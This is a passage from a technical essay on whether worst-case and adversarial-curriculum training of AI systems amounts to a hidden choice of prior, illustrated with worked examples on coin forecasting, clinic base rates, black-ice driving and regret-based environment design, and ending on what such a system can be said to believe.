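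The least favorable prior for forecasting coin tosses depends on the number of tosses. If the forecaster faces a logarithmic penalty and wants to do nearly as well as someone who knows the coin, this prior is the one that maximizes the expected information the tosses give about the coin. For one toss, it puts probability 1/2 on a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 on one that always lands tails. For two tosses, it gives a fair coin a probability of 2/17, or about 12 percent, and splits the rest equally between the other two coins.

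The one-toss prior is absurd as a belief. Anyone who held it and saw heads would be certain that the coin could never land tails, but if they planned a second toss, they would have to consider a fair coin possible again. The prior is quite sensible as a tool, because one toss can't distinguish a fair coin from a coin that is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and the prior contains no detail that the toss couldn't reveal.

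## The designer's judgment in the ambiguity set and the penalty

The claim that worst-case training hides a choice of prior is more plausible when it refers to the designer's choice of ambiguity set than to the least favorable prior, which nobody picks. The designer has to decide which distribution to put at the center of the set, how large to make the set, and which kinds of change to include.

The center and the size of the ambiguity set can matter equally. In *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) start from a nominal prior and minimize the worst-case error over all priors within a distance ρ of it. The statistician chooses ρ to reflect how much they trust the nominal prior. The solution is the ordinary Bayes rule when ρ is zero and the minimax rule when ρ is infinite.

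Suppose an instrument whose errors have variance 1 measures an unknown length, and the nominal prior for that length is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hardest prior in the set is also normal, with standard deviation 1 + ρ, so the best estimate is the reading multiplied by (1 + ρ)²/[1 + (1 + ρ)²]. A statistician who trusts the prior completely and one who sets ρ = 1 both have a best guess of 0 before the reading, but after a reading of 2 the first reports 1.0 and the second reports 1.6.

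### What the set leaves out

In worst-group training, the designer's main decision is how to divide the examples. Suppose an engineer has two diagnostic models with these error rates, and each combination of age group and hospital has equally many patients:

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Model Y | 6% | 14% | 10% | 10% |

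Both models make errors on 10 percent of patients overall. If the engineer groups patients by age, model X has the lower worst-group error. If the engineer groups them by hospital, model Y does. Grouping by age guards against any change in the mix of ages, but only if each hospital's share of each age group stays the same. The engineer may have reason to expect those shares to stay the same, or may object more to unequal errors between ages than between hospitals. The choice of groups is a judgment in either case, but only the first reason is a belief about future patients.

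Sims complained that economists who applied minimax methods to monetary policy had made this judgment badly. They allowed for errors in the coefficients of an approximate model of the economy. He thought it probably mattered much more that economists didn't know whether steady inflation affects output in the long run, or how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral that the central bank can't stop. The studies he reviewed all ignored that interest rates can't fall far below zero. In December 2008, seven years after he wrote, the Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero and kept it there for seven years.

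One of his formulas shows how the form of a model can hide an important uncertainty. A policymaker chooses x to bring ax close to a target y, without knowing a exactly. If a has mean 1 and variance 0.25, the choice with the lowest average squared error is x = y/1.25, so a target of 10 calls for x = 8. But if the policymaker takes 10 as the normal value of both x and y and models only departures from it, the model leaves out the reduction in x from 10 to 8. When the target rises to 11, the policymaker correctly raises x by 0.8, but ends up at 10.8 instead of 8.8.

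Sims suspected that economists avoid putting probabilities on publicly disputed questions and assert their own views instead. The least favorable prior gives zero probability to everything outside the ambiguity set, so a designer can guard carefully against small errors while treating large ones as impossible. This supports the claim that worst-case methods contain prior judgments. But designers also leave out possibilities that are hard to compute with, so leaving one out doesn't prove that anyone believes it is impossible.

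### Separating belief from caution

Instead of fixing the size of the set, a designer can charge Nature a price for moving away from the nominal distribution. For a fixed action with loss ℓᵢ in state i, Nature chooses probabilities qᵢ to maximize

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the nominal probabilities and λ is the price. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ has to equal the same constant at the maximum. This makes log(qᵢ/pᵢ) equal to ℓᵢ/λ plus a constant, so

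qᵢ = pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σ pⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/λ).

This is *exponential tilting*, the formula behind Hansen and Sargent's worst-case priors. Suppose the bad state has a nominal probability of 0.1, the action loses 1 in the bad state and nothing in the good one, and λ = 0.5. The worst-case probability of the bad state is then 0.45, or 0.86 if the loss is 2.

The calculation has the same form as Bayes' theorem, although a larger loss isn't evidence about the part. The nominal odds on the bad state are 1 to 9, and a loss of 1 multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, just as evidence favoring the bad state by 7.4 to 1 would. Doubling the loss multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, as a second, independent piece of such evidence would.

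The nominal probability is a better candidate for a belief than the worst-case probability, because it changes with the evidence but not with the loss. An inspector could have reached 0.1 by starting with a uniform prior over the crack rate and then finding 1 cracked part among 18. If 20 of the next 1,000 parts are cracked, the nominal probability falls to 0.022. The worst-case probability for a loss of 1 also falls, to 0.14, but it would change if the loss changed.

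There is another reason to locate the belief in the nominal distribution. At Nature's best choice, the objective above equals λ log Σ pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ), which ranks actions in the same order as the nominal average of exp(ℓ/λ). The cautious inspector therefore ranks actions just as someone would if they believed the nominal probabilities and their dislike of losses rose steeply with the size of the loss. The tilted distribution, by contrast, differs from one action to the next.

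If the divergence has a fixed limit instead, the worst-case probabilities still depend on the losses but no longer on their scale. With a limit of about 0.41, for example, the worst-case probability of the bad state is 0.45 whether the loss there is 1 or 2. For an action that loses only in the good state, the same limit allows that probability to fall to zero.

The nominal distribution at the center of the ambiguity set can itself reflect caution. Nguyen and colleagues favor normal nominal distributions partly because, when the noise is normal, a normally distributed quantity is the hardest to estimate for a given variance. They acknowledge that this choice amounts to a worst-case perspective. Whether a nominal distribution expresses the designer's beliefs therefore depends on how the designer chose it.

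### Partial trust in a prior

Statisticians looked for a compromise between Bayes and minimax rules long before the recent work on ambiguity sets. J. L. Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed one in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952). The statistician caps the risk in every state and then, among the rules that meet the cap, finds the one with the lowest average risk under a prior.

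Take the inspector with the original losses and a scan that is right nine times in ten, and suppose that past records put the rate of cracks at one in a thousand:

| Highest expected loss allowed | Best rule | Average loss if the records are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Hold the part 23% of the time, otherwise follow the scan | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | Follow the scan | 0.10 |
| 2 | Ship the part 44% of the time, otherwise follow the scan | 0.06 |
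| 4 | Always ship | 0.004 |

The first row is the minimax rule. Weakening the guarantee slightly, from 0.31 to 0.40, cuts the average loss by two-thirds. An inspector with some trust in the records would probably choose the weaker guarantee.

A closely related method minimizes (1 − ε) times the average risk plus ε times the highest risk. This is the same as guarding against every prior that puts weight 1 − ε on the records and weight ε on any other prior. If ε is 0.05, the probability of a crack can be anywhere from about 0.1 to 5.1 percent, and the inspector follows the scan. If ε is 0.01, the inspector always ships. An inspector who held ε as a credence that the records don't apply to this batch would also need an opinion about how often parts crack in such a batch, whereas the method assumes the worst.

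Recent methods build the ambiguity set from a posterior, so both the prior and the data help shape it. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, propose two versions. One includes every distribution within a given divergence of the Bayesian forecast for the next observation. The other includes every distribution whose divergence from the model, averaged over the posterior, is within a given limit. An older method finds a separate worst case for each parameter value and averages these over the posterior. Dellaporta and colleagues object that this does not yield a single, interpretable worst-case distribution.

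Enlarging the ambiguity set to make up for a bad center can make decisions far too cautious, because the larger set may also include unrealistic distributions. In *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas fit a normal model to data in which 20 percent of the observations are outliers. The true distribution has a divergence of 0.38 from the resulting forecast, while an unrealistic distribution with too high a mean has a divergence of only 0.18. Any set around this forecast that is large enough to include the true distribution therefore includes the unrealistic one too. They propose a posterior and a measure of distance that are less sensitive to outliers. With these, the true distribution is closer to the center than the unrealistic one is.

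More data reduces some of the need for caution. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish doubt about a model's parameters from doubt about the model itself. As the data determine the parameters more precisely, errors in the posterior stop mattering, but errors in the *likelihood*, the model's account of how the data arise, generally still matter. An inspector who has measured the long-run rate of cracks precisely may still worry that cracks come in clusters. A designer with plenty of data can therefore still have good reason to keep the ambiguity set from shrinking to a point.

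### Is a set of priors a belief?

Perhaps the designer's belief is the whole set rather than any one distribution in it. This view builds on *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), in which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. One condition is a liking for hedges, such as the worst-case inspector's preference for tossing a coin between two equally good rules.

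The set in their theorem need not match what the person considers possible. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, for example, has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. One person thinks the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and values each bet at 70 percent of its lowest expected payoff plus 30 percent of its highest. Another thinks the chance of blue is between 0.2 and 0.467, and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff. Both value a ticket that pays 1 on blue at 0.20, and one that pays 1 on red or blue at 0.53. They agree on the value of every other bet on the color too, so an observer can't tell from their choices which of them has the wider range in mind.

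Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) set out to fix this problem in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that Gilboa and Schmeidler's set represents "beliefs intertwined with ambiguity attitude in an inseparable way". If we instead treat the set as pure belief, everyone who uses the rule must have the same extreme attitude to ambiguity.

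Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, tried to recover the set of priors from a person's preferences. A person *unambiguously* prefers one option to another if the preference still holds when both are mixed with any third option in any proportion. These preferences determine a set of priors. One option is unambiguously at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. For someone who always judges options by their worst case, this set is the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

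The method assigns both people in the urn example the range from 0.2 to 0.467, which is wrong for the first person. Ghirardato and colleagues accept such limits because they assume an observer sees only choices. For example, they would attribute a single prior to someone who notices the ambiguity but ignores it. They also invite readers who dislike the term "perception of ambiguity" to call the set something else.

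With a relative-entropy penalty, the recovered set is an even weaker guide to belief. *A more robust definition of multiple priors* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2009) shows that when there are finitely many states, the set contains every distribution, whatever λ is. A large enough loss can shift almost all of the nominal distribution's probability onto any one state. Two inspectors with nominal probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 would have the same set, despite their very different best guesses.

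Klibanoff and colleagues' model represents belief with a probability distribution μ over the possible chances, and the attitude to not knowing which is right with a separate curve φ. For each option, the person works out the expected utility under each possible chance, applies φ, and averages the results using μ. Suppose someone gives equal probability to an urn with 60 blue balls and one with 60 yellow balls. A ticket that pays 1 on blue has an expected payoff of 2/3 or 0, and a ticket that pays 1 on red has an expected payoff of 1/3 with either urn. If φ is a straight line, the person values the tickets equally. If φ is the square root, blue scores 0.41 and red 0.58, so the person prefers red, although their beliefs are the same. As φ curves more sharply, the rule approaches worst-case choice. An exponential φ gives the same rule as the relative-entropy penalty on a prior, with the nominal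 prior as μ.

Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, doubted that the model separates beliefs, represented by μ, from attitude to ambiguity, represented by φ. Ordinary choices don't determine μ and φ. Identifying them also requires bets on which probabilities are correct, which markets rarely offer. Epstein also described a pair of urns in which a ball drawn from the first decides the composition of the second. Someone who learns more about the first urn should value a bet on the second more highly, but he argued that the model could allow for this only by changing φ, which is supposed to represent attitude.

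Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein's list of states left out what the person had learned. They gave the first urn six balls and described each state by the draws from both urns. The new information then rules out two of five possible compositions of the first urn, and updating μ is enough to explain the change. This answers Epstein's example, but it makes the distinction between belief and attitude depend on describing the states in enough detail.

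A set of priors can represent a belief. An inspector may think that between 1 and 5 percent of parts are cracked and have no more precise opinion. But another inspector could use the same set as a safety margin around a firm estimate of 3 percent. If both plan for the worst case, they make the same choices, so the set alone doesn't show what either believes.

### Penalties read as priors

A second way to find a prior in worst-case training is through a penalty on large parameters. Some worst-case problems have the same solution as ordinary training with such a penalty, which statisticians often interpret as the negative logarithm of a prior.

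Suppose a linear model predicts y as w·x, the loss is the absolute error, and an adversary can move each input x by a distance of up to ε. The adversary does most damage by moving x in the direction of w, or directly against it, whichever makes the error larger. This adds ε‖w‖ to the error, where ‖w‖ is the length of the parameter vector. For n examples, worst-case training therefore minimizes

Σ |yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + nε‖w‖.

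*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves the general result behind the second step. The maximizer of a score minus a penalty is also the *mode*, or highest point, of a density proportional to exp(score − penalty). Here the score is the negative of the summed errors. If the noise in y has a density proportional to exp(−|error|), then the trained parameters are the most probable ones given the data and a prior density proportional to exp(−nε‖w‖).

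The proof works for any score and any penalty, so on its own it gives as little evidence about belief as the complete class theorem did. This particular prior also depends on the amount of data. With a single parameter and ε = 0.1, the average size of w under the prior is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.001 for 10,000, because the adversary has more inputs to move.

The mode of a distribution is usually not the best estimate under it, either. Suppose someone observes w once, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and has a prior density proportional to exp(−|w|). If the reading is 0.8, the posterior mode is exactly 0, and training with this penalty would give the same answer. A Bayesian with that prior and squared-error loss would report the posterior mean, about 0.39. The mode can also move when someone describes the same model with different parameters, for instance by a variance instead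 of its logarithm.

Other worst-case problems don't produce a penalty on the parameters alone. If the loss in the linear example is squared error, the worst case for each example is (|error| + ε‖w‖)². Expanding this gives the term 2ε‖w‖·|error|, which depends on the data, so the expression doesn't split into a fit to the data and a prior fixed in advance. Gotoh and colleagues describe a similar penalty for small sets defined by a smooth divergence, where the worst-case loss is roughly the expected loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. For the action that loses 1 with a nominal probability of 0.1, and a limit of 0.005 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this adds 0.03 to the expected loss of 0.1. If the action loses 2 instead, it adds 0.06. Such a penalty depends on the losses and the nominal distribution, so it is not the logarithm of a prior over parameters.

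A familiar penalty can reflect caution more than belief. *Optimal Regularization Under Uncertainty* (2025) calculates the best penalty when the data may follow any distribution within a given radius of a nominal one. In one example, the nominal data consist of four points in the plane, at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). When the radius is very small, the best penalty strongly favors those four directions. As the radius grows, the preference fades, and at about 0.3 the penalty is close to the ordinary length of a vector, which treats all directions alike. This even treatment comes from the size of the radius, since the designer's best guess still allows only four directions. Reading the penalty as a log-prior would wrongly suggest that the designer considers every direction equally likely.

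## What worst-case training leaves in a trained network

An engineer can use a worst-case rule and treat its least favorable prior as only a step in the calculation. The rule and the prior may not be separable in this way in a network trained on an adversary's examples. Under common conditions, the network's predictions approach those of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution that generated the training tasks. If an adversary shifts that distribution during training, the shift can therefore affect the network's predictions after training ends.

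### How a training distribution becomes a working prior

Suppose a programmer has two coins, one that lands heads 20 percent of the time and one that lands heads 80 percent. For each training sequence, the programmer picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly, and a network has to estimate the probability of heads on the next toss. The penalty is the *log loss*, the logarithmic penalty from the loaded-die example.

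Of the training sequences that start with heads, four-fifths come from the second coin, so the next toss is heads 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. If the network outputs a probability q of heads, its average loss is −0.68 log q − 0.32 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.68. Training pushes the network toward that answer, which is also what Bayes' theorem gives for a fifty-fifty prior over the coins, though knowledge of the coins and the theorem need not be built into the network. If the programmer had used the second coin for only one sequence in ten, the answer would have been 0.38.

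*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four tasks that involved choosing between two slot machines. The networks had memory and saw a new task every 20 steps. After training, they behaved almost exactly like the best Bayesian agent for the distribution that generated the tasks. The slot-machine networks learned from rewards instead of log loss, so the result covers actions as well as forecasts.

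The networks' internal states matched the Bayesian's less closely than their predictions did. A Bayesian who predicts coin tosses needs only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are equivalent. A network may store the two sequences differently and still make the same prediction. Mikulik and colleagues caution that the result holds only if the network can represent the best solution and training finds it.

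In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They proved that the expected log loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the network's. Training a network to have a particular prior therefore only requires a program that samples tasks from that prior. When they did this for Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves, the network's predictions were nearly identical to the exact ones.

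Other kinds of training can produce agents that don't behave like Bayesians. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), ordinary training on sampled tasks makes agents neutral toward ambiguity, so they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. The paper's altered training procedures produced agents that respond to ambiguity itself, so a single prior may not describe their choices.

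### How closely networks match

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict labels in tables of synthetic data. They generated the labels with small random networks, which let them approximate the exact Bayesian prediction by long simulations. The transformers came very close to this prediction overall, but matched it less well on rare inputs. A tenth of the inputs accounted for 60 to 66 percent of the remaining discrepancy when the transformers had 64 examples to learn from, and for over 80 percent when they had 1,024 or more. Most of the discrepancy was near the boundary between the two labels.

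The gap widened when Hülskamp and colleagues stretched the inputs to two or three times their usual range without changing the rule that generated the labels. They also compared networks that differed only in their random seeds and training samples. For one type of small network, increasing the number of training datasets well beyond 10,000 reduced disagreements about the most likely label only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent of cases. A training distribution therefore largely determines a network's answers where it supplies many examples, but elsewhere the answers depend more on chance.

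How close a trained network comes to the Bayesian answer also depends on the type of problem. *Universal priors* (2026) found that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimates when its training problems came from two, five or ten randomly generated distributions. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), two-layer transformers were close to the Bayesian prediction when the structure shared by the sequences was visible. When that structure was hidden, transformers needed more layers and more training to close most of the gap.

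Some networks can't reach the Bayesian prediction. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) compared a simplified transformer with another architecture on the same tasks. With more training tasks, the other architecture's loss approached the Bayesian minimum, but the simplified transformer's leveled off above it.

### A changed base rate

Suppose 10 percent of a clinic's patients have a condition, and a test is right three times in four whether or not a patient has it. A positive result is three times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it, so it multiplies the odds by 3. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25.

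An engineer now trains a network on the test results to minimize the average log loss for whichever group has the higher loss, patients with the condition or patients without it. Because the test is equally accurate for both groups, forecasting is hardest when they are equally common. The least favorable weights therefore raise the condition's share from 10 to 50 percent. With those weights, a positive result raises the odds of the condition from even to 3 to 1, and the network outputs a probability of 0.75.

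| | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability after a positive test | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Reported probability after a negative test | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Average log loss, patients with the condition | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| Average log loss, patients without it | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Average log loss, all patients | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Worst-group training lowers the highest group loss from 1.87 to 0.56, as intended. But the reported probabilities are wrong for this clinic, where only about 25 of every 100 patients who test positive have the condition.

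These numbers can still lead to good decisions. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should refer patients whose probability of having the condition is above 10 percent. The network's odds are nine times too high, so the clinic can do this by referring everyone for whom the network's output is above 50 percent. But a doctor who treated the outputs as true probabilities and applied the 10 percent threshold would count the extra harm from a missed case twice, and would refer every patient, including those with negative tests.

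An engineer who knows the true rate and the final training weights can correct the network's output probabilities by dividing their odds by 9. The correction matters less when the evidence is strong. After a test result that multiplies the odds by 1,000, the network would output 0.999, and the corrected probability would be 0.991.

Reweighting groups doesn't always distort the forecasts. Suppose the engineer gives extra weight to one hospital's patients instead, and the network's inputs include each patient's hospital. The extra weight doesn't change how common the condition is within each hospital, so a sufficiently flexible network can still give the right probabilities.

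The network in the example also cannot learn the clinic's actual rate from experience. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) describe the prior of such a network as "baked into model weights", so changing it requires retraining. They instead trained networks on many priors and began each problem with 20 example datasets that indicated which prior applied. The networks' predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian who inferred the prior from the same examples.

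If the clinic's engineer trained the network on simulated clinics with many different base rates, the network could estimate the base rate from earlier patients' records, much as Robbins's rule does.

### A curriculum that chooses hidden facts

The training distribution for agents is often a *curriculum*, a changing selection of environments. *SPADE* summarizes a regret-based method from 2020 that trains two agents and rewards an adversary for finding environments where the second scores higher than the first. The method's inventors proved that at equilibrium the first agent minimizes its maximum regret.

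In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when such a curriculum also chooses facts that the agent can't observe. They point out that changing the odds of a fact is harmless if the agent can observe it. A driver who can see ice can slow down for it, whether ice covered 5 or 50 percent of the training roads. If the ice is invisible, the right speed depends on how common it is.

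In the first task, an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The apple is correct 70 percent of the time, so always choosing it has an expected return of 2.1, compared with 3.0 for always choosing the banana.

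The choice of fruit has the same form as the inspector's problem. Eating the banana has a regret of 3 if the apple is correct, and eating the apple has a regret of 10 if the banana is correct. The least favorable prior therefore gives the apple a probability of 10/13 (77 percent), and the minimax agent eats the apple with probability 3/13. If this agent always reached the last room, it would average about 2.8 at the true odds, only slightly below the best possible return.

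The actual curriculum never settled at 77 percent. Whichever fruit the agent favored, the curriculum could raise the agent's regret by making the other one correct, so the favored fruit kept switching. After 200 million steps, the agent didn't choose the banana consistently, and it had the lowest returns of the methods tested. Random sampling used the right odds for the fruit but made the rooms hard to learn, and the average return leveled off at about 1.0. The best results came from a curriculum that chose the number of rooms but kept the apple correct 70 percent of the time.

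The harm was greatest when the true odds were close to 77 percent, because a small shift in the training odds then changes which fruit is better. For such an agent, the solution of the game does not reliably predict the working prior, which depends on when training stops.

### Less ice, not more

In the second task, a car drives around a track with patches of black ice that don't appear in the images it receives. Ice covers about 6 percent of an average track, and heavy ice is rare. Jiang and colleagues warn that a curriculum might select icy roads and produce an agent that drives too slowly in good weather.

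The plain curriculum actually showed the agent *less* ice than random sampling did. A likely reason is that returns are higher on tracks without ice, so an agent that drives them badly has more to lose and its regret is higher. The table gives average returns on Formula 1 tracks that the agents had never seen:

| Ice on the track | Random sampling | Plain curriculum | Curriculum with true ice rates | Corrected curriculum |
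|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

On tracks with the usual distribution of ice, the difference between random sampling and the plain curriculum could be due to chance, because each average has a standard error of more than 20. The difference of 73 between the plain and corrected curricula is much more reliable.

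The plain curriculum also had the lowest returns on the iciest tracks, as you would expect from an agent with too little practice on ice. Worst-case training can therefore leave a network with an optimistic working prior. Knowing only that a network had worst-case training isn't enough to tell whether it will overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### Hard practice with the right odds

One remedy is to stop the curriculum from controlling hidden facts, as in the fourth column of the table. This works well on ordinary tracks but gives the agent little practice with heavy ice. The corrected curriculum can still choose icy tracks, but the agent learns from outcomes with the right odds.

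The method uses two simulators. The first runs the track the curriculum has chosen. At each step, the second copies the car's position and speed and draws new ice for the track ahead. It draws this ice from the true posterior, which combines the true distribution of ice with the ice conditions the car has met so far. If 5 of the first 20 sections were icy, the average rate for the rest is 17 percent, not 25, because heavy ice is rare overall. The agent then learns from the reward and the next state in the second simulator.

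Suppose the curriculum picks an unusually icy track. The agent practices recovering from a skid, but the outcomes it learns from don't make ice seem more common than it is. Jiang and colleagues prove that an agent that does as well as possible on these outcomes also acts optimally for the true distribution, in every situation that training covers. The corrected curriculum matched the best alternative on ordinary tracks and earned more than twice the return of random sampling on tracks with 40 percent ice.

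This weakens the claim that worst-case training must be a disguised choice of prior, because the adversary can choose which situations an agent practices while the designer separately sets the odds on which it acts. The designer still chooses a prior, but does so openly. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state and a good estimate of how common the hidden facts are. People who turn to worst-case training because they don't know the odds must therefore estimate them before they can use this method.

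### Situations the adversary leaves out

A worst-case curriculum can also leave a network with no useful behavior in some situations. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other, and the reward is 1 for finding it and −1 for choosing the wrong arm. An agent that guesses has an expected reward of 0, so its regret is 1, and it can't do better in both mazes at once. Regret in the ordinary mazes is never more than 0.9, so a curriculum that seeks the highest regret would keep choosing the T-shaped ones.

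The regret-maximizing adversary puts half its weight on each T-maze and none on the ordinary mazes. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and stands still in every ordinary maze is optimal under this prior and also minimizes worst-case regret. The minimax criterion ruled out wrong answers on Alice's third quantum state even when that state had zero prior probability, but here neither the prior nor the minimax criterion rules out standing still. The agent's behavior in ordinary mazes therefore depends on how training started and on chance.

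Beukman and colleagues observed this in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The adversary could show the agent the correct lever or hide it, and the rewards were ten times as large when it was hidden. The training curriculum almost always hid it. Afterwards, the agent chose roughly at random even when it could see the correct lever.

Their remedy is to play the game in rounds. Once the agent has minimized its worst-case regret, its behavior stays fixed in every situation that can arise in the environments chosen so far. The adversary then chooses from the remaining environments, and the process repeats. An agent trained this way always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one was correct, and did as well as before when it couldn't. In effect, each later round supplies a prior for situations to which the earlier rounds gave zero probability.

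This is also a problem for the correction by Jiang and colleagues, which assumes that the curriculum includes everything that can happen in reality. Beukman and colleagues note that an adversary may choose only a few environments, in which the agent can't improve. But they designed their experiments to produce this problem and gave the adversary exact values for regret. They acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing methods measure regret imperfectly.

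### When the agent can see the answer

The mouse that runs to the corner instead of looking for the cheese has a different problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main results that the agent can see the whole maze, including the cheese. The best route then doesn't depend on how often the cheese is in the corner, so the adversary can change those odds without making the best behavior any worse.

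Ordinary training can fail here because it rarely finds the exact optimum. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner then gets an average return within 0.001 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best can therefore produce this mouse, which will fail if the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment.

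Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret rules this out. If the mouse's worst-case regret is within 0.001 of the minimum, its average return is within 0.001 of the best possible under every distribution over the mazes in the set. In their experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling but still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

A mouse that always runs to the corner needs a reason to look for the cheese, not a more accurate prior. Worst-case training gives it that reason, which improves its use of evidence without giving it a harmful base rate. Black ice provides no such visible evidence, and the same kind of shift in training can make an agent drive worse.

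### Finding out which prior a network has

Engineers can't work out a network's training distribution from the stated objective alone. Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in each environment, so most methods estimate regret instead. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual estimates fail to identify challenging environments, and that the problem worsens as environments get larger. It proposes an estimate that finds hard cases more reliably. Two engineers who both aim to minimize the maximum regret could train on quite different environments if they use different estimates.

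The distribution of training environments also depends on the agent. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues explain in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) that the agent's performance affects which environments come next, so the same curriculum rule can produce different distributions for different agents. In their most complex simulated physics tasks, a common regret-based curriculum kept prioritizing environments that the agent rarely solved. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it learned to predict returns improved performance without changing the curriculum rule.

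Even a complete record of the training environments may not reveal the prior a trained network uses. Hülskamp and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers learned to fit straight-line relationships. When there were few distinct training tasks, the networks matched the Bayesian prediction under a prior limited to those tasks. Once the number of tasks passed some threshold, they instead matched the prediction under a prior covering the wider family from which the tasks came. Similarly, a network trained on thousands of coins might predict as if any bias were possible, not just the biases of those coins.

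The alternative is to infer the prior from the network's answers. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) does this with a simulation method and compares the result with both the training tasks and the wider family. A simpler version works for the clinic's network, which outputs 0.75 after evidence that triples the odds, implying a starting probability of 0.5. An engineer can repeat the calculation with weaker and stronger evidence. A single base rate accounts for the network's answers if the implied starting probability stays near 0.5, but not if it varies widely.

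## When a robustly trained AI system can be said to believe something

"The system's prior" can mean what the designers believed, an as-if prior that fits the system's behavior, or a probability that the system represents internally. Suppose a self-driving car can't see black ice and slows down on a mild, dry day. (Jiang and colleagues warned that a worst-case curriculum might produce such a car, although their curriculum showed the car less ice than usual.) Driving fast over ice has a loss of 9, driving slowly on a dry road has a loss of 1, and the other two combinations have no loss. Slowing down is then better if the probability of ice is above 10 percent.

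The designers think ice covers 1 percent of the road in such weather, and they used worst-case training because they feared crashes. Given the losses above, the as-if prior probability of ice must be at least 10 percent. Suppose researchers find a number inside the car's network that rises and falls with the actual frequency of ice and controls the car's speed. On this mild day the number is 4 percent, and the car slows down whenever the number is above 2 percent.

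So the car's "prior" is 1 percent, at least 10 percent or 4 percent, depending on what the word means. Deciding which of these figures the car believes, if any, requires a definition of belief.

### Belief as the best explanation of behavior

On *interpretationist* views, to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief helps to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Under this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of such views. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates his idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce.

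An interpretationist has two good explanations of why the car slows down. It may put the probability of ice at 10 percent or more and weigh the losses as given. Or it may put the probability at 4 percent and treat a crash as 49 times as bad as a needless delay, which means slowing down whenever the probability of ice is above 2 percent. Both explanations fit the car's speed on this one day, but if the car also calls gritting trucks as if it expected ice on 4 percent of the road, the second is better. If the car only ever chooses a speed on mild days, an interpretationist has no grounds for preferring either.

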